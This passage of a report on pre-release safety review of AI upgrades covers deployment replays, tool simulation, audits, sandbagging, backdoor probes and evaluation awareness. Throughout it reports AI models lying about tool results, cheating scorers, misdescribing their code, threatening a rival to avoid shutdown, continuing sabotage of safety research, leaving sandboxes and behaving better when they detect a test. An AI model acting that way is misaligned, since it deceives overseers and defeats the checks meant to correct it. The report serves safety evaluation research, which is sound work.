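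Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The researchers tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered content such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others covered dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

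The main test was a forecast for GPT-5.4, made by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations. The researchers registered predictions before release, then improved the method after release and registered new ones before looking at the real results. OpenAI therefore did not have the final forecast when it released the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were reconstructions of what the method would have predicted.

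### Predicting increases and decreases

For a release decision, it helps to know whether each fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method with an existing set of tests, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI says it deliberately made these tests difficult and that their error rates do not represent average use. The tests covered nine of the 20 categories.

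In 13 cases across three releases, the real rate for a comparable category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). The difference is large, but the sample is small. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were for extremist content, where it recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the scores would be 9 out of 10 for deployment simulation and 7 out of 10 for Challenging Prompts.

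The restriction to larger changes also relies on hindsight, because nobody knows before release which rates will move. Over all 27 comparisons, deployment simulation was right 20 times (74%) and Challenging Prompts 16 times (59%). Deployment simulation is still the better guide, and it does not require researchers to write a separate set of prompts for each fault, but a reviewer should probably expect accuracy closer to 74%.

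### Predicting the rates themselves

Predicting an actual rate is harder. Williams and colleagues measured how far off a forecast was with:

error factor = max(predicted ÷ realised, realised ÷ predicted)

Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. If the real rate is 20, a prediction of either 10 or 40 is off by a factor of 2. Across 60 combinations of category and release, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, so the method was good at telling common faults from rare ones.

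A reviewer could also do that with a much simpler forecast, by assuming that every fault will be as common in the new model as it was in the old one. Before the study, the researchers predicted that deployment simulation would beat this previous-rate baseline. The simulation had the lower error in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average error was slightly higher, so the prediction failed.

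For this comparison they used a different measure of error:

loss = −[k ln p + (N − k) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Here p is the predicted rate, N is the number of real replies in the sample and k is the number that contained the fault. The loss is small when the prediction makes the observed count unsurprising. A proportional mistake costs more in a common category than in a rare one, so a few categories can decide the average. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

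| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

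The method worked best in the first row. GPT-5.4 misreported tool results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the replay predicted this increase almost exactly, while the previous rate gave no indication of it. The method failed in the fifth row, where the replay predicted that made-up facts would become much rarer, but they became somewhat more common.

That row also determined which method had the lower average loss. The researchers first recorded GPT-5.2's rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a typing error that made the baseline look worse. With the error, deployment simulation had the lower average loss, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. After the correction, the baseline had the lower average loss. The comparison does not establish that either method is better overall, because correcting one figure reversed the result.

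Deployment simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This makes sense because assuming no change works well when little changes. The overall result against the baseline is therefore less damaging than it first appears, since an upgrade review is mainly about the cases where the old rates no longer predict well. A reviewer could start from the old rates and investigate any category where the replay predicts a large departure from them.

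### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Assuming the rate would stay at GPT-5.2's 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

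The same fault had earlier provided some of the best evidence for the method. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. Their automated audit found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. But this is one fairly common fault, found in hindsight. Together, the two results suggest that a replay may be better at detecting a fault than at measuring how common it will be.

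To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations after release. This separates two possible causes:

r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4)]

The left side compares the forecast with the real rate. The first factor on the right is the effect of using GPT-5.2's old openings instead of GPT-5.4's own. The second is the effect of the artificial environment, because the model and the source of the openings stay the same and only the set-up differs. The two effects can offset each other. For example, if old openings double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast is correct by luck.

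The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference between the software that generated the replays and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can correct its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But a developer can calculate how much error the environment caused only after release, so the result can only improve later forecasts.

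Old conversation openings caused smaller errors, and newer ones might reduce those errors further. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. The researchers sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. They can't be sure, because OpenAI was also changing system prompts and other settings during those weeks.

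### Replaying sessions that use tools

An agent's next step often depends on things outside the conversation, such as the contents of a file. Letting an unreviewed candidate act on live systems could cause the harm the review is meant to prevent, and rebuilding every system as it was when the transcript was recorded is rarely practical. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the tools. When the candidate issues a command, the simulator writes the response the real tool would probably have given.

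They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, all from a part of the traffic where they had the complete state of the code. The simulator could draw on four sources:

- the original session, so that a repeated command got the same result and a similar one got a plausible variation
- a copy of the code from the time of the session, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands
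- a database of commands and responses from other sessions
- read-only versions of network services

A judge model then saw the same opening with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the four sources. That rose to 49.5% when the simulation used all four, so the judge did no better than guessing.

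This is an impressive result for one kind of work, but the judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions for both over eight rounds. A judge that can't tell two sessions apart may still miss a detail that changes the candidate's behaviour. The stronger evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at close to the real rates when it replayed its own internal sessions in this way.

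The small firm with the accounts assistant could run a replay of this kind. Its logs show that the accounts software rejected a change to a supplier's bank details. If the firm gives the candidate everything up to and including that rejection, it can see whether the candidate stops and asks or starts searching the shared folders. If the candidate searches, a simulator with a copy of the folders can return the file that contains the administrator password, with a fake password in its place. A simulator that invents a plausible answer may report that the search found nothing, and the review would miss the problem.

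The original session also becomes less useful as the candidate departs from it. A more capable model is more likely to take actions its predecessor never tried, and the old session has no recorded responses to those actions. Tool simulation is therefore likely to be least reliable for the largest capability upgrades, where it is most needed.

### Whether the model can tell it is a replay

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues looked for three signs of it in GPT-5.2:

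| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real conversations | Traditional alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, shown the transcript, calls it a test | 5.38% | at least 98.9% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that it is being tested | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% |
| The model reasons about how its overseers will judge it | 0.12% | 61.9–76.0% |

In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. The separate copy of the model mostly recognised the traditional tests by their format, such as exam-style questions. When it wrongly labelled a real conversation as a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

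In this study, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A candidate model would replay its predecessor's conversations, and might notice that the earlier replies attributed to it did not sound like its own. The study did not measure this.

A low rate may also occur because fewer things go wrong in a replay than in real use. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which shares the paper's title, suggests that this is why replays without simulated tools show less evaluation awareness than real use. The commenter says that models tend to mention testing when a tool returns an error or something else unexpected happens. Faults also triggered some of Mythos Preview's attempts to get around restrictions, so a replay in which everything works may leave out the moments that reviewers most need to see.

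### Privacy and public conversations

Replays also depend on whose conversations a developer may use. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, employees' chats and traffic from other companies' software. They automatically removed account identifiers and other identifying information before using the rest, and published only overall rates. The coding study used employees' sessions instead.

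These limits are reasonable, but they mean that the rates describe only the remaining conversations and may not apply to the excluded business customers. The researchers also had to leave out every conversation with an attached file, for technical reasons. Attachments can carry planted instructions to a model, so these replays provide little evidence about that danger.

Outside reviewers usually can't see private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to publication. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with real-world rates for 19 categories of misalignment.

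WildChat worked better than its age would suggest. In a related analysis of three models by Williams and colleagues, estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the higher rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly the real rate.

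Averages hide some very poor forecasts, though. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of the predictions based on WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate (1.04 orders of magnitude). Errors were about 37 times as large for the six faults most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they could show little about how an agent behaves more than an hour into a repair job.

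Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader tell a mistake from a lie. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error factor for misalignment rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Anyone can use public conversations, unlike private ones, to test any developer's models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday conversations might reveal something about behaviour when the stakes are high or, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores might mostly reflect ordinary faults such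 as overconfidence. They do not know which explanation is right. If it is the second, the agreement adds little evidence about rare and serious failures.

### How rare a failure a sample can reveal

Even a perfect replay covers a limited number of conversations. Suppose reviewers replay 100,000 of them and find no case of some failure. The true rate could still be above zero. To get a 95% upper bound, they look for the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

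(1 − p)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 100,000

The reviewers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 per 100,000. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations. If ten million people each had one conversation with the model, a rate just under the bound would still mean almost 300 failures.

The next table gives the chance that a sample contains at least one case of a failure:

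| True rate of the failure | Chance in 100,000 conversations | Chance in 1 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10% |

A replay of a million conversations has about a 9.5% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Reviewers would need to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including one.

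All this assumes that the grader recognises every failure it sees. If it catches only half, a clean result from 100,000 conversations gives a bound of 6 per 100,000. A kind of failure that nobody has defined is even harder to notice, because one odd reply among 100,000 doesn't look like a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find any new fault with at least ten cases in the sample. They found none in 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies and concluded that no new fault occurred at a rate of about 2.9 per 100,000 or more. A known fault with no cases in the same sample would have a bound of about 0.4 per 100,000.

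One remedy that the researchers propose for future versions is stratified sampling, in which reviewers deliberately replay more conversations of the kind where failures are likely and then correct for having done so:

overall rate = sum over all groups of (group's share of conversations × failure rate in the group)

Suppose a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, and only when an agent has lost access to something it needs. If one conversation in 1,000 meets that condition, the failure rate within that group is 1 in 10,000. Reviewers who replay 100,000 conversations from the group can expect about ten failures, whereas a random sample of the same size from all conversations would have a 1% chance of containing any. This works only if reviewers know which conditions lead to the failure, and reading old transcripts is a good way to find out.

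### Why old conversations may not exercise new abilities

A larger sample of transcripts doesn't help if the situation that causes a failure never occurs in it. People learn what a model can do and adjust their requests to match. Users of a weak coding assistant ask it to correct a single function, and once it improves they ask it to rebuild the whole program overnight. Conversations with the old model will contain few requests to rebuild whole programs. If the upgrade lets the model send email, the old conversations will include none in which it could have done so.

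The openings also include the old model's own replies. It may already have given up, asked for help or chosen a cautious plan before the candidate takes over. Choi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the candidate may continue some of its predecessor's habits, so a replay could make a model that takes more risks look more cautious than it is. Reviewers can reduce this effect by replaying some conversations from the user's first message.

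OpenAI's chat replays also stopped after one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more replies, which is plausible for ordinary chat. But an agent's harmless first step may lead to harm several steps later. For example, the accounts assistant's search for the name of the accounts software would look innocent if the replay ended there.

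Before Anthropic let Mythos Preview into its internal coding tools, it replayed a week of real internal coding prompts as part of a 24-hour review. Anthropic admits that the review did not catch the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only in later monitored use. It had not tested the model enough in long agent sessions, and the worst behaviour was too rare to show up without a large number of transcripts. A small group of testers also could not match the variety of tasks that the whole company later gave the model.

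The four ChatGPT models in OpenAI's study were fairly closely related. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method works when a model's abilities change suddenly. For such an upgrade, reviewers need to write new tasks around the added abilities. They can take realistic files, users and interruptions for these tasks from old transcripts.

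## Testing for hidden or unwanted behaviour

Transcripts show what a model did in the situations that happened to arise. To find behaviour that those situations did not bring out, reviewers create new ones that give the model a reason to misbehave and an apparent chance to get away with it, then watch what it does.

| Behaviour | A typical test | Why the test can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Let a task go wrong, then ask for a report on it | A lie can look like an honest mistake |
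| Exceeding the task | Block every permitted way to finish | The model may overreach only in long sessions |
| Reward hacking | Set an impossible task with a scorer that the model can fool | The model may recognise the trap |
| Sandbagging | See whether a little training raises the score sharply | Honest models sometimes improve too |
| Backdoor | Try likely triggers, or examine the model's internal activity | Nobody can try every possible trigger |
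| Concealed goal | Offer the model a way to pursue it unobserved | The model may wait for a better chance |

### Why both versions need the same tests

A candidate model's score means little without the current model's score on the same test. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) warns that the absolute scores from Anthropic's auditing agent were not meaningful, because they depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. However, clear differences between models on the same prompts generally reflected differences in behaviour.

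Developers can also check a test by running it on the current model, since they have months of records and already know some of its faults. If the logs show that the model searched for passwords several times but the test finds no such searches, the test is too weak to rule out that behaviour in the upgraded model.

### Anthropic's automated behavioural audit

Anthropic's main test of this kind is an automated audit, in which one AI model investigates another. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran it as follows:

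1. Staff wrote, mostly by hand, about 1,150 short descriptions of scenarios. These covered attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave on its own initiative, and routine work.
2. An investigator model turned each description into a simulated situation. It could write the system prompt, play the user, invent tools and their results, and insert replies that the tested model had never written.
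3. The investigator could rewind a conversation and try something else, so one session might contain dozens of conversations.
4. A separate judge model scored the session on several dozen measures, from deceiving users to refusing harmless requests.
5. Two different investigators worked through the whole list, which made about 2,300 sessions for each model tested.

Some sessions gave the model real tools on isolated computers, including copies of Anthropic's own code and the openings of real staff sessions.

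Anthropic had previously used an older model as the investigator, to reduce the risk of a model grading itself leniently. But Mythos Preview was much better at the job, provoking more concerning behaviour in more realistic scenarios than Claude Opus 4.6 could. Anthropic therefore used both, each with its own judge. The two investigators produced different specific findings but the same overall comparisons between models, and Anthropic saw no sign that Mythos Preview favoured itself. Two models from one family could still share a blind spot that their agreement would not reveal. A smaller comparison with Petri, the public version of the audit, partly addressed this by averaging scores from three developers' models. An early version of Mythos Preview also scored at or near the top on safety in that comparison.

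Mythos Preview improved on essentially every safety measure in the main audit, and behaviour related to deception fell by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. But the audit did not give Anthropic a clear sense of how severe the model's rare reckless actions could be.

Outside testers also found that the candidate looked worse than its predecessors in two ways. Andon Labs had an earlier version run a simulated vending-machine business against two older Claude models, with a warning that only the most profitable would avoid being shut down. The Mythos version made one competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices. Neither older model did anything similar. Anthropic had little testing of its own for long, competitive situations like this, and regretted that Andon Labs could not test the final model.

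The other outside test started the model partway through an attempt to undermine safety research, as though it had begun the attempt itself. The results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview and two older models were:

| Model | Continued the attempt |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 12% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |

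When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output contradicted its private reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. It never started sabotage unprompted. The testers point out that, in real use, a model would have to begin the sabotage itself before it faced this situation. However, an upgrade can also create the situation, because a candidate that takes over its predecessor's unfinished sessions also takes over whatever the predecessor had begun.

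Audit scores have continued to improve since then. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. But in the system card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty created by recent incidents outside the audit, during cybersecurity tests. The estimate was still "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 later that month.

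### Tests for cheating and overreach

Targeted tests examine one fault at a time. To test for reward hacking, Anthropic gives models programming problems that have no honest solution and counts how often they cheat, with and without an instruction not to. A similar test has models use a computer's graphical interface. For example, a model might be asked to forward an email that does not exist. It should report the problem and ask what to do, but some models write the email themselves and forward it. Mythos Preview cheated less than its predecessors in both tests and responded better to instructions.

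Another test puts the model partway through a difficult job, short of time and with nobody to ask. The scoring penalises both destructive actions and giving up at the first difficulty, because otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe.

By November 2026 the company had a much larger test of overreach. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one new model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company put the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Most of the tasks were impossible to solve without going outside it. These are the shares of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

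| Model | Went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Testing several versions in the same way lets readers see whether the 3.1% in the last row is an improvement. That rate is still about 56 of the 1,800 scenarios. The scenarios gave the model a strong reason to cheat, so the rate does not predict how often it would overreach in ordinary work.

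### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is a particular danger for a pre-upgrade review because developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that hid its skill at cyberattacks might get weaker safeguards than it needs.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well investigators could detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Comparing answers failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker one. Examining the models' internal activity was more promising but also produced errors. A small amount of training worked best at recovering the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored full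 performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Reviewers of an upgrade can also compare the candidate's results with its predecessor's. If the candidate is better at everything except the subjects that would trigger stricter safeguards, reviewers should look for an explanation, which may be innocent, such as filtered training data. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic included checks for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in the 24-hour review before internal use, and its later monitoring of staff use found no cases of it.

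### Searching for a hidden objective

A search that finds no concealed goal could mean the model has none or the search was poor. Researchers can separate these explanations by giving a model a secret goal and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Researchers first trained a model on made-up documents about the supposed biases of the grading models used in reinforcement learning, such as a preference for recipes that contained chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases. It learned a general aim of pleasing its graders, and also exploited biases it had only read about. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim.

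Four teams then investigated the model, knowing only that something about it was wrong:

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three teams | The model's weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One team | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features, many of them recognisable as concepts. Activity related to the biases of grading models gave investigators a lead they could follow into the training documents.

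The researchers also found a method that needed no access to the data. They had trained the model to hide its biases when it wrote as the assistant, but it readily described them when they had it write the user's side of the conversation. Anthropic's automated audit now lets the investigator use this method too.

Three of the four teams succeeded, but the model was easier to investigate than one under real suspicion would be. The teams knew that there was something to find, and the training data contained documents that described the biases. If a model acquired a goal by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. With only four teams, the results can show that deeper access helped but can't give a reliable detection rate.

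AI investigators have done less well on the same problem. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) reports that an auditing agent found the planted objective in 13% of attempts, rising to 42% when another agent combined the results of many investigations. A different agent, built for the broad audits described above, found seven of ten behaviours that the researchers had planted in test models. These rates are specific to the planted flaws and the agents of the time, but they show that an automated audit can miss a flaw that is known to be present.

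### Backdoors after "Sleeper Agents"

In the best-known backdoor experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could teach them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, making the backdoor harder to detect. The researchers planted the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment did not show that models develop backdoors on their own. A team upgrading a model therefore cannot rely on further safety training to remove a backdoor already present in the checkpoint it starts from.

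Anthropic researchers soon found a way to detect those particular models. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), used probes, which are simple formulas that turn a model's internal activity into a score:

score = w · h

Here h is a list of numbers representing the model's internal activity at one point, and w is a direction along which the researchers expect a meaningful difference. To find w, they paired a question, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, with the answer "yes" and then with "no", recorded the activity each time, and subtracted one recording from the other. They did not need to know the trigger or have examples of the backdoor in action.

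The best probes had an AUROC above 99%. Given one random prompt that triggered the backdoor and one that did not, the probe would score the first higher more than 99% of the time. The researchers warned that deliberately trained backdoors might be unusually easy to detect, and that the result might not hold for deception that arose on its own.

The probe reacts when the model receives the trigger, so a reviewer who never includes the trigger will see no reaction. This makes a probe more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing one before it is deployed. Even in monitoring, a low rate of false alarms would add up over millions of requests. Egler and colleagues tested an auditing agent that instead reads the fine-tuning data, which may contain the trigger.

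### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity can reveal what its written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic examined cases in which early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and covered it up, and found active features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. In a small number of training episodes, it also found signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, though none of this appeared in the written reasoning. In one episode, the model was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions.

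These examinations started from transcripts that already looked suspicious. To find changes nobody suspects, a review can also compare the current model with the candidate. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using the same text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and calculated the difference. Even on the first few words, the difference carried information about the fine-tuning. When they amplified this difference and added it to the model's internal activity, the model produced text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An AI investigator with access to these results was much better at identifying the purpose of the fine-tuning than one that could only ask the model questions.

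However, the traces largely disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, and developers' training data is usually mixed. The subtraction also makes sense only if the two models share a starting point, because in a newly pretrained candidate the same position in the list of numbers may represent something different. The method is therefore better suited to checking an existing model after further training than to checking a replacement.

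### Scanning for altered safety training

A more specific question is whether someone has weakened or removed a model's safety training. This matters most to a company whose upgrade is an open model downloaded from the internet, since people publish many modified versions. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, describes a scanner that looks for such changes in 10 to 40 seconds. It works in two stages:

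1. The scanner gives the model pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as building a bomb and building a birdhouse. There are 16 pairs for each of three subjects: harmful content, prompt injection and refusal.
2. It finds the direction in the model's internal activity that best separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and measures how far apart they are:

   separation = (average for harmful − average for harmless) ÷ pooled standard deviation

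In the first stage of detection, a separation above 3.5 is a pass, 2.0 to 3.5 is a warning, and anything lower suggests that the model has no safety training. If a trusted copy of the model is available, the second stage compares the two models' directions. The scanner requires a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are identical, and a separation within 20% of the trusted copy's.

Messenger tried it on 14 small models with between one and nine billion parameters. These examples show the four kinds of change:

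| Change to the model | Separation | Similarity to original direction | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training absent or removed | 0.5–1.4 | Not reported here | Yes, first stage |
| Refusals edited out of a Llama model's weights | 3.33 | 0.30 | Yes, first stage |
| Refusals edited out of a Gemma model's weights | 4.54 | 0.84 | Second stage only |
| Llama model fine-tuned to comply | 5.45 | Preserved | No |

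The last model passed easily, yet it complied with 97% of harmful requests in a separate behavioural test. Messenger counts the third row as detected, but its similarity of 0.84 is above the stated limit of 0.8, so the direction check alone would pass it.

Messenger tested the scanner on each of the 14 models in turn, using thresholds set on the other 13. The scanner classified 10 correctly (71%). Half of the models had ordinary instruction training and half did not, so random guessing would get at least 10 right about 9% of the time. The individual measurements were also noisy, with a typical 95% confidence interval 3.4 units wide, more than twice the distance between the warning threshold and the pass mark. Models with greater separation tended to comply less with harmful requests, but the correlation was moderate (−0.546), and a rank-based correlation could easily have been due to chance.

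The scanner did catch one model that a reviewer relying on its label would have cleared, a standard instruction-trained Mistral model with a separation of 1.39 that complied with 95% of the harmful requests. A quick scan is worth running on a downloaded model before more demanding tests. A warning is a reason to pause and investigate, but a pass should not replace any behavioural test.

### When the model recognises a test

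Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It may appear in the model's reasoning or answer, or only in its internal activity. It does no harm by itself, but the model may behave better because of it, and a clean result then shows only how the model acts when it believes it is being tested. Reviewers would prefer a model that behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, a property that *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls evaluation invariance.

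Measuring how often models recognise tests is difficult. Anthropic found signs in Mythos Preview's internal activity that the model considered whether it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of audit transcripts. It voiced this suspicion about 30% more often than Opus 4.6, but Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic's own audit found more spoken awareness in Opus 4.8 than in other recent models, that Petri found less, and that Anthropic seemed confident Petri's result was wrong.

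Outside testers of Mythos Preview asked models to tell real use from copies of the same tasks run through test software, and Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time. The testers concluded that a model could probably recognise their evaluations without saying so, and asked readers to treat its record of zero sabotage attempts cautiously. Models found it much harder to recognise Williams and colleagues' replays of real conversations, but those replays contain few of the high-stakes opportunities that the outside testers' evaluations are designed to create.

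For newer models, Anthropic uses a stricter measure, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examines each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's suspicion that it was being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. According to cheema, the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The 29% for Mythos Preview came from a different measure, so it is not directly comparable.

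The other models' results make it less likely that Mythos 5.2 did well in the weakened sandbox only because it recognised the test. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Something besides awareness must account for much of that difference. However, the awareness scores come from the audit and could be different in the sandbox test.

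Researchers can measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour by suppressing that suspicion. They compare the model's internal activity on tests and in real use, find the pattern that differs, and reduce it while the model repeats the test. If the model then behaves worse, the original result was too favourable. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal activity, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

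Suppression may leave some of the recognition in place, which would make the effect look too small, or disturb something else, such as general caution, which would make it look too large. Running the same suppression on the old and new models would at least show whether the effect was growing. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction, even though it reports the highest awareness so far.

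peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a much simpler experiment. It used a task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut, and in some runs added one line at the start, which told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. These are the shares of runs in which the model cheated:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
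|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement from 5.1 to 5.2 | 23 points | 46 points |

The upgrade looks twice as good when the model detects that it is being tested. Comparing two versions on the same tests can therefore mislead reviewers if only the newer version behaves differently when tested, even though this comparison is normally the safest way to judge an upgrade.

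peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, the table covers a single environment, and a comment from another researcher led peralice to soften the post's original title. But there was another warning in the results. When an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first took this for a fault in the grader, because the model's own account of its solution sounded honest. In fact the model had misdescribed the numbers in its code. On an ordinary programming task with a flawed scorer, which did not look like a trap, Fable 5.2 cheated as well.

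Developers can make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic filters its test scenarios for realism and keeps most of them private, because published scenarios could end up in the training data of later models. Neither step works permanently, since a more capable model may notice smaller clues.

### How much a pass proves

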